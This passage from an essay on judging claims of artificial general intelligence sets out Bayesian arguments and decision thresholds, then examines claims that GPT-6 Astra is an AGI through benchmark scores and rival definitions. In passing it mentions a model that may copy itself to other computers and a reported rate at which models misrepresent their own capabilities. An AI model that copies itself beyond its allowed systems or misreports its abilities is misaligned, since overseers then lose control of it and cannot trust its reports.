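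Rushing finds a rule in the second group's arguments: behaviour is no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability. The reason might be that the system has "symbol grounding", a connection between its words and the things they refer to. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the system has the ability, $E$ its success in a test, and $A$ the presence of the theoretical feature. Rushing states the rule as four conditions:

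$$
\begin{aligned}
P(H \mid E) &= P(H) \\
P(H \mid E, A) &> P(H \mid A) \\
P(H \mid \text{not-}E, \text{not-}A) &< P(H \mid \text{not-}A) \\
P(H \mid E, A) &> P(H \mid E)
\end{aligned}
$$

Success alone doesn't change the probability that a system has the ability. Success does raise that probability if the system has the feature, and failure lowers it if the system lacks the feature. Among systems that succeed, those with the feature are more likely to have the ability.

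Rushing proves that anyone who accepts all four conditions must also believe that a system is *more* likely to have the feature if it fails than if it succeeds. An example shows why. Suppose these are the probabilities that a system has the ability:

| | With the feature | Without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Failure | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If 20 per cent of successful systems have the feature, the probability of the ability after a success is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The rule requires the same probability after a failure. But failure lowers the probability in both columns, so the total can stay at 0.42 only if a larger share of the failures, 53 per cent, have the feature. In Rushing's example, a dustbin that fails to answer our questions would become more likely to have symbol grounding.

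This is a good argument against ignoring behaviour altogether. Rushing also rejects a milder rule, that behaviour is very weak evidence without a theoretical reason, because it usually leads to the same absurd result, but that argument is less convincing. Suppose someone thinks the feature is rare in machines, and gives a machine a 2 per cent chance of having it after a success and a 1 per cent chance after a failure. If the machine has the feature, they put the probability of the ability at 90 per cent after a success and 30 per cent after a failure. If it lacks the feature, the figures are 1.1 and 1 per cent. Overall, the probability of the ability is 2.9 per cent after a success and 1.3 per cent after a failure. This person treats a single success as weak evidence without believing anything absurd.

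Rushing recommends considering several theories of how a system might produce the behaviour and giving each a probability. Unexpected behaviour should then change our opinion of the theories as well as of the system. This still leaves the question of when to act. Suppose that wrongly accepting a claim would cost $C_1$ and wrongly rejecting it would cost $C_2$. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when its probability is greater than

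$$\frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

| Decision | Assumed costs | Accept the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a model that may be able to copy itself to other computers | Missing the ability is 99 times as bad as a false alarm | 1% |
| Choose which of two theories to investigate first | Both mistakes are equally bad | 50% |
| Replace a department with a system that may be able to do its work | Wrongly trusting the system is 19 times as bad as waiting | 95% |

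These invented ratios show why one threshold can't serve every purpose, though people will disagree about the real ones. If the earlier table of passes were about a dangerous ability, the sceptic who started at 5 per cent would have reason to restrict the model before the first test. After three passes raised the probability to 59 per cent, the sceptic would have good reason to keep the restrictions but not to replace the department. Testers can help both of Rushing's groups by reporting a probability and letting each group apply the threshold that suits its decision.

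A government can also test a system for dangerous abilities without first settling whether it is generally intelligent. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

### Who decides

A company that announces AGI may gain customers and investors, and its critics have reputations to protect. The two sides can limit the influence of these interests by agreeing on the criteria before anyone knows the results, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks. Neither side can then adjust the standard to suit a particular system.

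OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong reason to agree on criteria, because their contract depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a legal dispute. Willison recounts a report that the companies had agreed on a more definite test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could estimate those profits, but they have little to do with general intelligence. A company might make that much from a system that only designed medicines, and would earn nothing from a generally intelligent system that it gave away.

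The agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 relied on an expert panel's judgment instead. The revenue-sharing depended on the panel's verdict, and so did Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft if it didn't, so it made sense to give the decision to outsiders. But the announcement named no members and gave no criteria. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts were supposed to decide.

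The panel has probably lost the job of verifying AGI. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. In April 2026, they made the revenue payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress and made Microsoft's licence to models and products, which lasts through 2032, non-exclusive. Their announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or the rights to research methods. The companies haven't publicly said that any other part of the contract still depends on a verdict about AGI.

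A future panel could avoid some of these problems by publishing its definition, the probability it requires and the rule for combining scores before it sees any results, but it would do better to keep the tasks secret. Members who disagree about AI could each propose tasks they expect to expose a weakness or reveal an ability. The panel would also need a procedure for replacing faulty tests.

### Better tests and moving goalposts

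According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that when machines master something we thought uniquely human, we decide it was merely mechanical. Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, defends changing the tests. Scientists need more sensitive tests as they learn more, so they don't keep one benchmark for a question for ever.

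Both can be right about different cases. Changing the test is justified when there is evidence that a system could pass the old one without the ability it was meant to measure. Critics should then apply the new test to people as well, and say beforehand what result they would accept. They are moving the goalposts if their only reason for changing the test is that a machine has passed.

| Change | Reason for it | Assessment |
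|---|---|---|
| Chess stops counting as a sign of general intelligence | Deep Blue played at world-champion level and could do nothing else | Justified |
| Long conversations with experts replace five-minute chats | Interrogators took ELIZA for human about as often as GPT-4o | Justified |
| ARC-AGI-3's games replace the earlier puzzles | Developers could train on puzzles very like the private ones | Justified |
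| To match a typical adult, a system must make a Nobel-worthy discovery | It can already do what typical adults do | Moving the goalposts, since typical adults would fail |
| An original proof stops counting because it combines known methods | An AI system found one | Moving the goalposts, unless critics also discount human proofs that do the same |

A contributor to Leiter Reports made the kind of prediction that Chen and colleagues complain about. The contributor argued that language models can fill gaps between their examples but can't go beyond them, so there was "no reason to expect" original proofs from them. AI systems produced such proofs within the year. The contributor could decide that the theory was wrong, or that original proofs don't require going beyond the examples. The second answer would need support other than the proofs themselves. Without it, the theory no longer predicts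 any particular failure, and further failures can't count in its favour.

People who believe that AGI has arrived can also change the standard, by making it easier to meet. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse them of replacing the original idea of flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions with high scores on benchmarks. People may adopt an easier definition, but they should say so and not claim to have met the original one. Similarly, if a system fails at planning a project, its supporters need a reason other than that failure to decide that planning was never part of general intelligence.

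## Applying the steps to the claims made for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to about this time, "and I think it might be about this model". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

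Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, was blunter. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI had trained Astra on NVIDIA's chips and that NVIDIA had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang had good commercial reasons to say this whether or not Astra was generally intelligent, so his announcement is hardly evidence either way.

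### Restating the claim

The AGI Society, which runs a research journal and conference, said on 10 September that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web reports that Brockman used one of OpenAI's definitions, "systems generally smarter than humans", but this includes neither a test nor a threshold. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked of the phrase, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

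Brockman came closest to naming a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. Asked whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning, he replied that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to that person's needs, however it stores what it learns. This is testable, but he didn't say how to test it. He also thought that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor.

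Huang's position is less clear, because he had already said in March that "AGI has already been achieved", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*. If that was true, Astra was not the first AGI when it arrived in September. The claim that Astra is an AGI is separate from the claim that it was the first, which also needs evidence that earlier systems fell short. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google would accept that Astra is an AGI but not that it was the first. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do an open-ended range of other things. On this view, both Astra and the first large language models qualify.

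Three more demanding definitions turn the claim into something a tester could check:

- Astra does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues call this "Competent AGI".
- Astra works autonomously and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires.
- Astra can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is ARC Prize's definition.

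### What AGI Society compared

AGI Society's researchers collected the published results for Astra and compared them with the tests and frameworks proposed for general intelligence since Turing. They ran no tests of their own. Besides the imitation game, the coffee test, ARC-AGI and the Marcus-Brundage tasks, the proposals included psychometric tests, Atari games, measures of how long a task a system can complete alone, and benchmarks for robots, self-driving cars and automated science.

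Some of the tests had no Astra result to report, so AGI Society entered "Prior GPT evidence" in the rows for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. OpenAI's launch results don't include either test, or anything like the coffee test, a university degree or a trial in an ordinary job.

Using earlier GPT models as evidence is reasonable only if Astra would probably do as well. This is uncertain for the imitation game, where ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, so greater ability doesn't guarantee a better result. OpenAI also reports that Astra is three times less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misrepresent its own capabilities, and a model trained to be open about what it is might be worse at passing for a person. Nobody can explain in detail how a large language model produces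 most of its answers, so almost any such model would pass the Lovelace Test on a loose reading.

Most of the scores on AGI Society's list come from OpenAI's launch announcement, which gives these figures for Astra and Sol:

| Test | OpenAI's category | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Academic | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Academic | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Academic | 64.6% | 22.4% |
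| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic | 57.2% | Not given |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional | 41.4% | 18.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Professional | 61.2 | 60.9 |

Astra improved greatly on some tests and hardly at all on others. On the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score, it scored 0.3 points higher than Sol but lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.7. Fable 5.1 also led on Humanity's Last Exam, with 65.0 per cent. Anyone who thinks Astra was the first AGI therefore has to explain why these two tests don't matter, or accept that Fable 5.1 may have been AGI before it.

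Few of the scores come with a human baseline. Astra's 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench is more than double Sol's score, but the announcement doesn't show whether a competent office worker would get 30 per cent or 95. Astra's 72.6 per cent on OSWorld gives credit for partly completed tasks, so it isn't necessarily the share of tasks that Astra finished.

### Which Astra took the tests

The scores come from several configurations of Astra. Its 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 depended on a harness that preserved its reasoning. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave it extra instructions, such as to avoid unnecessary test files and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI also ran two of the cybersecurity tests without the public product's safeguards. Astra scored 100 per cent on one of these, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into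 working attacks, a task the public product would have refused at launch.

The extra instructions and missing safeguards are defensible for a company that wants to find out what its model can do, and OpenAI disclosed them in the announcement. But the scores in the launch table don't describe one system, because no single configuration produced them all.

### Who solved Navier–Stokes

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down. This was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and because the announcement came so soon after the statements, the solution could easily look like proof that Astra deserved the praise.

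AGI Society explains that an internal OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, produced the proof. Astra was then used to formalise it, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) credits "OpenAI's internal experiments", which is correct but doesn't distinguish between the models.

The division of labour between Astra and the internal model affects how they score on the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks. One task is to translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra's work on Navier–Stokes is good evidence for that task, although a full test would need many proofs from different fields. Another task is to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, but anyone who accepted an equally important theorem instead would have to credit it to the internal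 model. Counting both tasks for "OpenAI's AI" would give a single system two successes out of ten for work done by two systems.

The internal model's proof is still weak evidence about Astra. The two models come from the same company and probably share methods, so a breakthrough by one makes it somewhat more likely that the other is very good at mathematics. The proof provides almost no evidence about whether Astra can run a payroll.

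### What else could explain the scores

Stored answers no longer plausibly explain Astra's performance in mathematics, because OpenAI reports that it has contributed to two new results. The first concerns pairs of prime numbers that are close together. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped to reduce it to 186, although "helped" leaves it unclear how much of the work was its own. Astra also improved part of a formula for unusually large gaps between primes that nobody had improved in more than 80 years.

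The cybersecurity scores are more ambiguous. Astra's training data may have included the old vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, so OpenAI built a second version with vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100 per cent to 39 per cent on the new version, and Sol's from 78.5 to 5.5 in the announcement's original figures. Familiarity with the old vulnerabilities may explain part of both falls, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. But Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities, so it can't have relied only on recall.

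The ARC-AGI-3 recordings give some idea of how Astra succeeded. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of play. In one note, Astra recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median successful player on nearly every level, so it can't have succeeded by trying moves at random.

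These observations don't rule out heavy practice on similar games. OpenAI's announcement gives few details of what Astra trained on, such as its "targeted training for professional environments". Such training makes the professional scores weaker evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar work.

Heavily optimised prompts probably explain little of Astra's record scores, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a separate suspicion among independent researchers and benchmark creators that the scores depend on them. With its extra instructions, Astra scored 53.3 per cent on the main FrontierCode test, slightly below Claude Fable 5's 53.5. Even in ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, about eight times Sol's score.

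### How far the results extend

There is good evidence that Astra would do well on more small games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and on more hard problems in mathematics. Predictions about other kinds of task are much less secure. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" and not the rest of human intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

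Walsh disputes the step from the tested tasks to all the others. His prediction is useful because a tester could check it. If he is right, Astra hasn't matched every human cognitive ability, but it could still be a Competent AGI.

OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, a set of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations (EconoTimes, 2026), so an important test of paid work is missing. The computer-use tests are a poor substitute because Astra took roughly 40 minutes for each task in OSWorld 2.0, whereas many jobs involve projects that last for weeks and colleagues who change their minds.

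The launch results also didn't include a test of Brockman's own criterion, learning from a user. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of finding details in texts of up to 512,000 tokens, but that measures recall within a single document. To test whether Astra learns from a user, someone would have to teach it an unfamiliar job over several weeks, correct its mistakes and see whether it stopped making them.

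A result for GPT-6 Astra may not apply to its successors. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and later released GPT-6.2 Astra, so people who say "Astra" in December may mean a different model from the one Brockman described.

### The verdict under each definition

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues for the first definition. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus had replied to Huang that there was "no evidence and no definitions" behind the announcement, and pointed to the ten tasks in his bet. Forrester criticises Marcus, objecting that several of those tasks seem closer to tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and that independent critics keep raising the standard.

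Forrester is right that the ten tasks are too hard a standard for human-level intelligence, and Marcus is right that Huang gave no definition. But the evidence that Astra meets a lower standard is still missing. To show that Astra is a Competent AGI, someone would have to compare it with skilled adults across ordinary writing, planning, office work and learning. Astra surely beats the median skilled adult in some subjects, including mathematics. It is not yet clear whether it does so on *most* non-physical tasks, but its mediocre scores for professional work suggest that it more likely doesn't.

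Under the charter's definition, the case against Astra is strong because Astra can't do manual work at all. If the definition covers only work done on a computer, Astra should at least match professionals on most clearly specified freelance projects. Even the best published score on the Remote Labor Index, 41.3 per cent by a newer model, falls short of that.

Under ARC Prize's definition, the disagreement is over whether Astra's scores are enough to show general intelligence, not over the scores themselves. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says in OpenAI's announcement that Astra effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". TNW reports that his colleague Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The two statements are consistent because Kamradt's is about a set of games and Knoop's is about every skill a human can learn. Joscha Bach makes a separate complaint, that today's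 models need too much training material. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this because it counts only the moves made during a game.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and complains that it lacks a "creative spark". He told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. That is a strange objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, since a system that could do everything Goertzel does would have human-level intelligence. His point about creativity is more serious, but the new results on prime numbers are evidence against it, at least in mathematics.

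Rebecca Johnson rejects the exercise at the first step. She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. This is a fair criticism of Huang's post, but it is less persuasive against a claim that specifies its terms. People can find out whether a system outperforms humans at most paid work without agreeing on what AGI means.

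### What changed by December

Astra's most famous score, on ARC-AGI-3, soon stopped being unusual. ARC Prize lists 96.37 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and 97.46 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a similar score in November. If saturating this benchmark had made Astra an AGI, at least three companies would have had an AGI by mid-November.

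The speed of the change has two possible explanations. Other companies may have given their models the same ability to learn new games, or they may have trained them on large numbers of games like these once the benchmark was public. Further scores on ARC-AGI-3 can't distinguish between these explanations, but scores on a new format might. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation, where a system has no fixed goal to discover.

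In the table below, a claim counts as defeated only if there is direct evidence against it. Some unresolved claims are still very improbable, because they require so much, most of which nobody has tested. The probabilities are rough judgments, and a reader with different priors could reasonably choose different ones.

| Claim about GPT-6 Astra | Status | Probability that it is true | Main reason |
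|---|---|---|---|
| It can do an open-ended range of tasks | Supported | Over 99% | It handles language, code, mathematics and software |
| It learns small unfamiliar games as efficiently as people who complete them, if it can keep its reasoning | Supported | About 95% | Its results on 55 private games |
| It is a Competent AGI | Unresolved | About 30% | Excellent at mathematics, but few comparisons with people at ordinary work |
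| It can learn any human skill as efficiently as a human | Unresolved | Under 5% | ARC-AGI-3 covers one narrow kind of learning |
| It matches people at every cognitive task | Unresolved | Under 5% | A single clear failure would refute it |
| It outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Defeated | Under 5% | It can't do manual work, and even newer models fail most freelance projects |
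| It was the first system able to do an open-ended range of tasks | Defeated | Under 1% | Earlier language models could too |
| It found the Navier–Stokes proof | Defeated | Under 1% | A stronger internal model did |
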